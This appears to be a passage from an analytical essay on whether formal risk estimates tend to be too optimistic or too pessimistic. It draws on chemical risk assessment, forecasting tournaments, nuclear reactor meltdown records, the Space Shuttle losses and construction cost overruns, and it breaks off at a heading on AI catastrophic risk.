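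Cautious assumptions also multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst sets each at twice its expected value, her answer is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk.

The compounding is just as strong when measured in percentiles. Suppose the five factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow normal distributions, and that each logarithm has the same standard deviation, σ. The 95th percentile of each factor is then 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale. If an analyst sets all five factors at that level, her estimate of the product is 5 × 1.645σ, or 8.22σ, above the product's median. But the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √5 × σ, or 2.24σ, because independent errors partly cancel. Her estimate is therefore 3.68 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.99th percentile. The risk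 has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being worse than she estimated, although each factor had a 1 in 20 chance of being worse than she assumed.

Suppose an analyst estimates a risk by multiplying together the 95th percentiles of five independent, lognormally distributed factors. If each 95th percentile is three times the factor's median, she will report a risk 243 times the median risk and about 80 times the expected value. The actual 95th percentile of the risk is only about 12 times the median.

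This calculation assumes that the factors are independent and that she knows their percentiles. If one gap in her knowledge affects all five factors, their errors don't cancel, and in the extreme case the product stays at the 95th percentile. If she is overconfident, what she calls the 95th percentile of each factor may be the 70th, which would put the product at about the 88th.

Nichols and Zeckhauser agree with Quiggin that errors grow as understanding shrinks, but they think the errors overstate risk rather than understate it, because an upper bound is further from the expected value when the evidence is poor. Forecasts of how many lives air bags would save were considered far apart if they differed by a factor of two, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. New products are especially affected, because nobody knows how widely people will use them,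 and the risks of the older products they would replace often go unassessed. Quiggin, by contrast, expects formal analysis to favour innovations.

The same agency could err in both directions. In 1985 the EPA tightened the limit on lead in petrol, and critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with benzene, a carcinogen. Analysts based the benzene estimate on workers who had breathed more than 1,000 times the concentration in ordinary air, and extended it to the whole population. For lead, they counted only effects that studies had found near current levels of exposure. They estimated that the rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease and stroke, but this covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that the methods used for carcinogens would have given a figure many times higher. The analysts left things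 out, so the lead estimate was probably too optimistic for the reason Quiggin gives.

Nichols and Zeckhauser do not defend the most likely figure either. Suppose scientists give a 90 per cent chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. Using the upper figure exaggerates this risk about fivefold, while using the most likely one understates it by almost half. Quiggin criticises best projections for the same kind of understatement.

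In 1991 the magazine of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint, reporting that federal assessments still mixed policy judgements with science. The Mercatus Center (2012), a research centre with similar sympathies, argued that this distorts estimates of what regulations achieve. An agency that exaggerates a hazard also exaggerates the benefit of its own rule. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration is too cautious in approving medicines because it worries too much about approving a harmful drug compared with holding back a useful one, partly to avoid blame. That is a bias in decisions, though, and could exist even if the agency's risk estimates were accurate.

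In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration responded to claims in Congress that risk experts were overcautious by suggesting that Congress might be wrong.

### Selection for alarm

The optimizer's curse makes risk estimates too pessimistic, rather than too optimistic, when a regulator picks out the hazard that looks worst among many. Suppose thirty chemicals each cause 10 cancers a year, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will average about 16, so that chemical will usually do less harm than estimated. The lowest will average about 4, which understates that chemical's risk, even though the estimates are unbiased across the whole list.

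Selection can also happen inside a single assessment. The EPA used data from the most sensitive strain or species of animal tested, so, as Nichols and Zeckhauser point out, the exaggeration grows with the number tested. Suppose each species gives an independent estimate of the human risk, with lognormal errors whose standard deviation is a factor of three. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5 times too high with three species and 5.4 times too high with ten. Testing more species would make the chemical look worse even if it revealed no new danger. The practice is usually defended on the grounds that some people are more sensitive than others, but some are also less sensitive, and the number of cancers in a population depends on them all.

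The direction in which selection biases estimates therefore depends on who selects. Estimates tend to be optimistic for projects that developers choose because they look promising, and pessimistic for hazards that regulators and journalists choose because they look dangerous. Many of Quiggin's best examples are investments that somebody wanted to build, while his critics' best examples are substances that somebody wanted to control.

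### Pessimism that extends across risks

Experts may also select themselves, since people who think a danger is grave are more likely to make a career of studying it. A survey of specialists may therefore contain an unusual number of worried people. But specialists may also be more worried because they know more. One test is whether they are pessimistic about risks unrelated to their field. A virologist has no special reason to expect more asteroid strikes than other people do, so if she expects more pandemics and more asteroid strikes, her temperament may explain part of the difference.

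Clancy (2024) had to choose between two groups of forecasters when he asked, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, whether faster science does more good than harm. Both groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 170 people, about half of them subject experts and half *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting contests. They discussed the questions first within their own group and then with the other, revising their answers as they went. The table gives the median final forecasts that a disease would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period.

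| Type of pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The experts were more pessimistic in every column, about natural diseases as well as engineered ones. That could reflect general pessimism, although a good understanding of epidemics would also affect both answers. The groups differed far more about extreme outcomes. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times as many annual deaths from new biological dangers as the superforecasters' do, and an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high.

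He leans towards the superforecasters. The choice matters a lot in his model, because under the experts' figures faster science could be a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than about a century of present welfare. He considers the tournament the best available source because its participants had forecasting records, access to expertise and prizes for accuracy, but he doesn't claim its forecasts must be right.

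If the experts are also pessimistic about unrelated dangers, that would support his choice, but not conclusively. They might have a good reason to be pessimistic about all of them, such as a justified belief that governments respond badly to emergencies. A correlation also can't show which group is miscalibrated, since superforecasters who gave low figures for every danger might be too optimistic. The superforecasters' past success came on short-term questions, and the tournament's accuracy prizes covered only questions about 2024 and 2030.

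The historical record doesn't clearly support the lower figures either. The influenza of 1918–19 killed 40 to 50 million people, more than 2 per cent of the world's population at the time. If a natural disease does that about once a century, the chance of another such pandemic by 2100 is roughly even, far above both groups' forecasts. Medicine has improved greatly since then, and the dispute is partly about how much that helps.

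### Counting false alarms

Another way to look for pessimism is to collect past alarms and see how many were false. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, did this in 1995, and other critics of regulation produced similar lists. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked the claims. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts in universities, industry and campaign groups, and compiled 88 alleged cases, most of which came from Wildavsky's book and a few others.

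Hansen and Tickner retold the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases qualified:

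- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in humans.
- American regulators were slow to allow the irradiation of food, which later reviews found safe to eat.

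About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only part of the danger, or the dispute was about swapping one risk for another. One such swap involved nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens in the body but also prevent botulism. American regulators reduced the permitted amount instead of banning them.

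Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people ignored. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. He says, for example, that they treated deliberately conservative regulatory assumptions as true values. If so, an exaggerated estimate could serve as evidence that the alarm it caused was justified. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article for the Cambridge Network that their definition of a false alarm excludes any scare that didn't lead to a regulation. For example, large studies found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but Hansen and Tickner describe that scare as an unregulated alarm because regulators never restricted the vaccine.

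That exclusion makes sense for counting how often governments regulate harmless things, but much less sense for deciding whether people overestimate risks, because a false estimate is false whether or not a regulator acts on it. The standard of proof also affects the count. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans", so a harmless chemical may remain unsettled indefinitely. If every unsettled case were harmless, the count would rise from four to more than thirty.

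Sorting alarms into true and false also hides the size of the error. Wildavsky held that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests and lakes. Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk because a federal research programme found damage to some high-altitude spruce and fir forests, although it did not find that most forests had suffered. An estimate could have overstated the damage tenfold and the alarm would still count as true. In a discussion of false positives, the National Academies warn that actual problems are seldom so black and white.

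Neither list of errors is a random sample. Critics nominated the 88 cases as false alarms, while the European Environment Agency's editors chose most of their other case studies as examples of warnings that went unheeded. Nobody has counted all the precautionary rules that could have been mistaken, or all the early warnings that officials rightly ignored. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published their criteria so that others could repeat the work. Their study is good evidence that many famous "false alarms" were not false, but it can't establish which type of error is more common.

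### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree, first, about whether omissions usually push estimates in one direction. Quiggin expects the missing possibilities to be mostly harmful, at least in domains such as environmental health. Nichols and Zeckhauser found omissions in environmental health that made estimates too high. Assessments of polluted groundwater ignored the chance that people would discover the pollution and drink something else, and estimates of the greatest individual risk assumed that a person spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. But the estimate for lead left out women and most men, which made it too low. The direction of the error depends on whether the analyst omits ways for people to be harmed or ways for them to protect themselves, and neither side has counted which kind of omission is more common.

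They also disagree about whether analysts and officials already correct for what the models miss. If an agency's upper bound is 80 times the expected risk, a further allowance for unknown dangers might only make a bad estimate worse. Officials may also correct in the other direction. The National Academies note that the protection conservative estimates provide depends on whether risk managers compensate for them when they set standards, and Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that officials who know the figures are inflated will start to discount them. Two agencies that publish the same estimate could therefore be acting on very different beliefs about the danger. Engineers who assess their own machine may make no allowance for unknown dangers, and a margin intended for uncertain inputs may be too small for an accident nobody imagined.

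The last disagreement is about how far findings from fields where predictions can be checked apply to unprecedented risks. Evidence that railways cost more than planners predict has little direct bearing on the risk from a new pathogen, and superforecasters' success at predicting elections might not carry over to predicting human extinction. The evidence for pessimism has the same weakness, because it mostly comes from examining how agencies choose their assumptions. Hardly anyone has been able to compare an estimate of a few cancers per million people with the number that occurred.

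## What happened where estimates could be checked

Estimates of cancer risk are hard to check, but estimates of reactor meltdowns, spacecraft losses and railway costs can be compared with what happened. These comparisons can be used to test both parts of Quiggin's hypothesis, that formal risk estimates tend to be too optimistic and that this bias is larger when the problem is poorly understood. The sample is biased, because people are most likely to check an estimate after something has gone wrong.

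### How engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown

Official estimates of reactor risk began as guesses. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, considered an accident that might kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In 1965, contractors calculated a yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^16, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophe. The AEC did not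 believe the numbers and never published the work.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a much more careful study from 1972. Sixty people spent three years and about $4 million on what became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). They used *event trees*. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed. That path to a melted core has a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year. The team traced thousands of paths and added them up:

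core-melt frequency = Σ (frequency of the initial fault) × (probability that the safety systems fail, given that fault).

Hardly anyone had seen a whole safety system fail, so the team used *fault trees* to estimate how likely that was. A fault tree works backwards from a failure such as "no emergency cooling" to the pump failures, valve failures and operator errors that could cause it. Some data existed on these causes.

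Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures gives too low an answer when the failures share a cause, such as a maintenance mistake that disables two pumps at once. The same is true of the layered arguments about black holes.

The team then multiplied again to estimate the harm. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* gives the worst case as an example. The team put the chance of a large release at 5 in a million per reactor-year, and the chance of weather that would carry it over many people at 1 in 1,000. An accident with both would cause 48,000 cancers, so the worst case added about 0.0002 expected deaths per reactor-year.

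The team estimated the total probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. It expected most melts to kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought an omission was unlikely to change the overall risk significantly.

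By then, American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Even if the true frequency had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would have been an 82 per cent chance of no meltdowns in that time, so the record was still too short to test the estimate.

Like the EPA's analysts, Rasmussen's team could leave out either paths to harm or ways of avoiding it. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama illustrates both. It broke out in March 1975, after the team had circulated its draft, and burned for seven hours. It affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and the operators had to improvise repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely. The final version of the study added an appendix estimating the risk from such fires.

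### Three Mile Island

In 1978 a committee led by the physicist Hal Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. Its members admired the method, but found that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainties, dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and considered only reactors running at full power. They also thought the summary claimed far more than an analysis of two reactors could support. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

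On 28 March 1979, pumps in the secondary cooling system failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps delivered no water because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened as designed and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of it melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

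Rasmussen's team had been right about the type of accident. Engineers had worried most about huge pipe breaks, but the team had found that small leaks mattered more. It had also predicted that the plant would contain the damage from such an accident. But it had not traced a path in which operators switched off the pumps because they misread a meter. According to Resources, it had apparently not considered the hydrogen bubble that formed in the reactor either. Bartel points out that the team had analysed a different make of reactor.

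Quiggin infers that Rasmussen almost certainly underestimated the chance of more severe accidents. Other things being equal, a missing accident path makes the estimated total too low, by an amount that depends on how likely that path was. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis committee, said in 2015 that Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

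Nordhaus (1979), in *How Should We Revise Our Beliefs About Nuclear Power Safety*, compared the study's totals, rather than its individual paths, with the operating record. He calculated that if the study was right, the chance of such a severe accident so soon was about 1 in 80, with a range of 1 in 17 to 1 in 625. His best estimate for accidents that kill at least one person was about 2,000 per million reactor-years, compared with the study's 32.

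That sixtyfold increase is based on a single accident. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years, and one accident in 400 reactor-years is 2,500 per million reactor-years, close to Nordhaus's figure. Dividing one by the time until the first accident also tends to give too high a rate. If accidents happen at random at a steady rate, the estimate will be too high 63 per cent of the time, and at least 44 per cent too high half the time. But it will be at least sixty times too high only about one time in 60.

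Someone who trusted the study would have revised her estimate much less. If she treated its factor of five as a 90 per cent range with a lognormal distribution, one accident would raise her central estimate only about 2.6 times, to around 83 per million. To get near 2,000, she would have to decide that both the estimate and the stated range were wrong.

In *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, analysts at the Los Alamos laboratory defended the study. They found the amount of radioactivity that escaped consistent with the study's probability for a release of that kind, and they expected the health effects to be too small to measure. Nordhaus's revised figure is for fatal accidents, and it is doubtful whether Three Mile Island was one.

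### Counting meltdowns after Fukushima

Later studies had more accidents to count. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts 3 to 5 core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, when only about one would be expected at a cautious modelled rate of 1 in 10,000. *General Conclusions* counts 11 in 14,400, or one every 1,300 reactor-years, which is 10 to 100 times the frequency in safety assessments. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five in about 15,000, or one every 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The five are one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011.

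International guidelines recommend a core-damage frequency of at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for older plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. The table shows the probability of at least that many accidents in 15,000 reactor-years if every reactor had exactly met one of those limits and accidents were independent.

| What counts as an accident | Number | Chance at 1 in 10,000 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 |
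|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, and Fukushima as one | 2 | 44% | 1% |
| The same, plus Chernobyl | 3 | 19% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Each damaged core separately | 5 | 2% | 1 in 1.8 million |

The last row overstates the conflict, because one tsunami struck all three Fukushima reactors. The record fits the limit for older plants reasonably well on the other two counts, but it does not fit the stricter limit on any count. Most reactors in the record were old, however, so it can't be used to refute a claim that new ones meet the stricter limit.

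Defenders of plant models object to pooling data from the world's reactors because they regard each plant as unique, and as different from its own earlier self once engineers have modified it. Wheatley and colleagues reply that most existing reactors belong to one generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers, and that every major accident had precursors elsewhere. Their regional comparison gives both sides some support. Since 1980, plants in the United States and in northern and western Europe have had similar estimated frequencies, around 1 in 10,000. The estimate for eastern Europe over its whole history is about five times higher, even without Chernobyl. Earthquakes and a tsunami account for much of the figure for Japan, Korea and India.

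The choice of statistical model also affects the estimate. *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014) compared four models and three definitions of an accident, using data from 1952 to 2012. When less serious accidents were included, the assumption that accidents are independent no longer held. A model that let the risk vary over time then showed a larger increase in risk after Fukushima than the standard models did.

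The estimates look even worse when accidents are counted by cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* concludes that accidents costing over $1 billion happen about a hundred times as often as analysts estimate. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* also counts accidents by cost, and so finds more than three times as many as studies that rely on the official severity scale. However, Rasmussen's damage figures excluded the plant itself and the electricity it would have generated, so comparing his estimates with these counts would partly measure losses he had not tried to estimate.

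### Evidence from near misses

Wheatley and colleagues also used near misses, which are more common than accidents. For each near miss, analysts estimate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. They add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. For example, twenty near misses with a 1 in 1,000 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, give a frequency of 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year.

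Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC calculation that American reactors had a core-damage frequency of about 1 in 430 from 1969 to 1979. That is 46 times Rasmussen's estimate. The NRC's figure is probably somewhat too high, because the NRC counted Three Mile Island as certain to end in core damage, although the stuck valve might have closed. After that accident the estimated frequency fell about a hundredfold. Wheatley and colleagues find that the recent record supports the current model figures for American plants, which are below 1 in 10,000 and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 at well-equipped plants in safe locations.

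So the models seem to have been much too optimistic when reactors were new, and roughly right later. Quiggin would predict this improvement from analysts' better understanding, but owners also rebuilt the plants. At Beznau in Switzerland, for example, they spent half a billion dollars on protected safety systems. The test itself depends partly on the models, because analysts use them to judge how close each near miss came to disaster. Analysts also have to fill gaps in the models, since the NRC's had left out 30 per cent of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

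As with the chemical warehouse, even a large error in the estimated frequency might not change the decision. Wheatley and colleagues assume that an accident costs society $100 billion on average and happens once in 10,000 reactor-years. The expected cost is then $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the harm from fossil fuels. At the historical frequency of 1 in 3,000, the cost would be about 0.33 cents per kilowatt-hour.

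Nobody will be able to check the estimates for the newest designs this way. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, criticises manufacturers' claims of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for one design and one in about two million for another. Four hundred reactors of the first design would have to run for 4,000 years before an accident would be expected. When the estimated frequency is this low, the chance that the analysis is wrong matters more than the estimate itself. The WISE paper also cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette as saying that statistical studies "almost universally" find that the models dramatically understate the risk. Wheatley and Sornette also co-wrote the more favourable 2018 comparison.

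### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to the official inquiry's report, he recorded answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

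NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. That is a rate of 1 in 68 flights, although so few losses are compatible with any risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19. The chance of at least two losses would have been 39 per cent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right.

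The managers were far too optimistic, but their figure did not come from a formal model. According to a NASA document that Feynman quoted, the Shuttle's probability of success was necessarily very close to 1 because it carried people. He contrasted this with a count by the range safety officer, who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Since the count included early mistakes and special care could reduce failures, Feynman thought a risk a little below 1 in 100 might be achievable. His rough estimate from past rockets was far more accurate than the managers' figure.

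NASA had avoided formal risk calculations partly because an early one was too pessimistic, according to Trudy Bell and Karl Esch's *The Space Shuttle: A Case of Subjective Engineering* (1989). An analysis for the Apollo programme had put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home safely below 5 per cent. Seven Apollo crews later set out to land on the Moon. Six of them landed, and all seven returned safely.

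NASA analysts later re-estimated the risk across the whole Shuttle programme, using a formal model and everything they had learned by then. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin et al., 2011) put the risk of loss at around 1 in 10 on the early flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. If that is right, even the engineers who told Feynman 1 in 100 had been about ten times too optimistic about the flights up to then. At 1 in 10, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, and the chance of one or none was 27 per cent, so the record neither confirms the revised figure nor rules it out.

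### Railways, roads and dams

Hundreds of construction projects can show whether estimates are generally biased, which a few disasters cannot. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the inflation-adjusted final cost of each of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimate at the time the authorities decided to build it.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun |
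|---|---|---|
| Railways | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

Almost nine projects in ten cost more than planned. If errors had been equally likely in either direction, only about half would have gone over. The estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data covered.

The sample is not random, because it contains only projects with usable records. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues thought this probably made the overruns look smaller, since well-run projects are more likely to keep and release good data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, object to measuring overruns from the estimate used in the decision to build. Authorities often enlarge or redesign a project between that decision and the signing of contracts, and overruns measured from the contract are much smaller. This objection matters for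 judging the builders, but the earlier estimate is the right baseline for judging whether the decision relied on an optimistic figure. Part of the overrun measured from it may still have paid for additions to the project.

The same group also studied benefits, comparing forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005). Railways attracted about half as many passengers as forecast on average, so the rail forecasts were strongly optimistic. The road forecasts were slightly pessimistic, with actual traffic about 9 per cent higher than forecast, although half of them were wrong by more than 20 per cent.

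Omissions by planners are only one possible explanation for the cost overruns. Flyvbjerg suspects that promoters often understate costs deliberately to get approval. The optimizer's curse would also produce overruns if governments build the projects with the best estimates. Whichever explanation is right, the overruns are a reason to add an allowance to future estimates, as some governments now do. But they are evidence for Quiggin's explanation of the optimism only to the extent that planners were honest and the overruns came from things they had left out.

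### Whether good surprises make up for bad ones

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that it can be useful not to foresee a project's difficulties. He had visited 11 development projects financed by the World Bank, including a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh that relied on local bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found new supplies elsewhere and began research into other fast-growing plants. The planners might never have built the mill if they had foreseen the problem, but they had also failed to foresee that people would solve it. Hirschman called this the *hiding hand*. He argued that people underestimate a project's difficulties and their own ingenuity by similar amounts, so the two mistakes roughly cancel.

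If Hirschman was right, Quiggin's argument about omissions would fail for projects of this kind, because a model that left out both unexpected costs and unexpected benefits would be roughly accurate. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (Flyvbjerg 2016) tested the idea with data on 2,062 projects of eight types, including dams, railways, power plants and buildings. Flyvbjerg reasoned that if Hirschman's pattern were typical, unexpected benefits should outweigh unexpected costs. Costs averaged 39 per cent above estimates, and benefits fell slightly short of forecasts. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from these data that Hirschman's pattern occurred in only about a fifth of projects.

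This is probably the most direct test of whether surprises are usually bad, since it counts good and bad surprises on the same scale. Its main weakness is the data on benefits. Many projects have cost data but no comparable record of benefits, and for transport projects the usual measure is traffic soon after opening. Comparing traffic with its forecast misses benefits that nobody thought to forecast, such as the mill's research into new plants. Lavagnon Ika (2018) complained in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man, because Hirschman was writing about how people solve problems, not about the ratio of costs to benefits. The data also leave out projects that nobody started because the difficulties looked too great, some of which would have succeeded if Hirschman was right.

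Even so, the case for the hiding hand depends on unrecorded benefits large enough to offset an average overrun of more than a third. Some projects may have had benefits that large, but no one has shown that this is typical.

Forecasts of what new technologies will cost, by contrast, tend to be too pessimistic. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng et al., 2021) checked earlier forecasts for technologies such as solar panels and wind turbines against actual costs in 2019. Both the experts and the statistical models had underestimated progress in almost every technology. A government that used those forecasts to compare solar power with coal would have overestimated the cost of solar.

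### New technology and larger errors

Showing that errors grow with ignorance requires comparing estimates for familiar and unfamiliar things. The best example is *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), which used confidential company data on 44 chemical and fuel plants in North America. Its measures included the share of each plant's cost spent on technology that nobody had yet used commercially.

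After allowing for the plant's complexity and how thoroughly the company had defined the project, each additional percentage point of the plant's cost that went on unproven technology lowered the ratio of estimated to actual cost by about 0.003. If the estimate for a conventional plant came to 90 per cent of the final cost (an overrun of 11 per cent), the estimate for a similar plant with half its cost in unproven technology would come to about 75 per cent (an overrun of 33 per cent). Each new step in the process also reduced production in the second half of the first year by almost 10 per cent of what the designers had promised.

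Electricity projects only partly fit this pattern. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *An International Comparative Assessment of Construction Cost Overruns for Electricity Infrastructure*, examined 401 projects. On average, nuclear plants went over budget by 117 per cent, hydroelectric dams by 71 per cent, wind farms by 8 per cent and solar plants by 1 per cent, even though engineers have been building dams for far longer than solar plants. Size and repetition seem to explain the difference better than the age of the technology, because a solar plant consists of thousands of identical panels while every dam has to be designed for its own valley. One could reply that a builder understands the thousandth panel better than a new dam. That is reasonable, but it makes understanding hard to measure except by how accurate the estimates turn out to be, and the hypothesis could not be tested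 if understanding were measured that way.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Experts often underestimate their uncertainty even when they have no project to promote. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared physicists' published values for quantities such as the speed of light with the much better values available later. The later values fell outside the physicists' stated margins of error considerably more often than they should have.

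In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an uncertainty of 4. The modern value is 299,792, which differs from Birge's by four times his stated uncertainty. Most leading measurements in the decade before had also been too low, while several from the nineteenth century were too high. The physicists were overconfident, but the term "optimistic" doesn't apply because no harm depended on whether light was faster or slower than they thought.

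People who forecast as part of their job are also overconfident. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined more than 13,000 forecasts of the American stock market by chief financial officers. The officers gave ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the next year's return, but only 36 per cent of the ranges did. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) found that professional economists were on average 53 per cent confident in their forecasts but were right 23 per cent of the time.

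A range that is too narrow makes a risk estimate optimistic only when harm lies in one tail. Suppose a dam fails if a flood rises three standard deviations above an engineer's central forecast. Using a normal distribution, she puts the chance of failure at 0.13 per cent. If the true standard deviation is twice what she thinks, the chance is 6.7 per cent, about 50 times higher. She has understated the chance of an unusually small flood by the same factor, but a small flood doesn't threaten the dam. If the fatal level were instead three standard deviations below her forecast, the same overconfidence would make her too pessimistic, because she would put the chance of failure at 99.87 per cent when it was 93.3 per cent.

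Andrea Saltelli and three colleagues argued in *Climate Models as Economic Guides* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that climate modellers' stated uncertainties are at best lower bounds on the true ones. The UK Meteorological Office had estimated its own model's structural errors partly by comparing it with other groups' models. But the models share approximations, methods and data, so they may all be wrong in the same way, and the Office described its estimate as a likely lower bound. Saltelli and his colleagues note that 111 of 114 models predicted more warming than occurred over the preceding 15 years. This error was pessimistic rather than optimistic, and they grant that natural variation may explain part of it.

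### The lean and its growth with ignorance

The strongest evidence that estimates are too optimistic comes from the costs of large projects, where samples run to hundreds and the great majority of errors are underestimates. The reactor record for the 1970s also suggests optimism, but that evidence rests on very few accidents. Neither supports a claim about formal models in general, because the physicists, the Apollo analysts and the forecasters of energy costs made errors that were neutral or pessimistic. Estimates seem to be too optimistic mainly when someone wants to build the project being assessed, and when it can go wrong in more ways than it can go unexpectedly well. Both conditions hold for a railway or a reactor, so these records cannot separate a promoter's influence from the effect of leaving things out of the estimate.

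There is less evidence that estimates become more optimistic when a problem is less well understood. Of the studies here, only the one on chemical and fuel plants measured novelty directly and allowed for other causes, and it used 44 plants whose owners had agreed to take part. The worst errors about reactors and the Shuttle came early, which also fits the claim, but engineers were improving the machines while they learned to assess them. Other cases don't fit. Planners got no better at predicting the cost of roads and railways even after thousands had been built, and forecasts for solar power were too pessimistic even though the technology was changing quickly. The record fits a weaker claim better, which is that people make larger errors about things they understand poorly, and that whether those errors are optimistic depends on what they are estimating and why.

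## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

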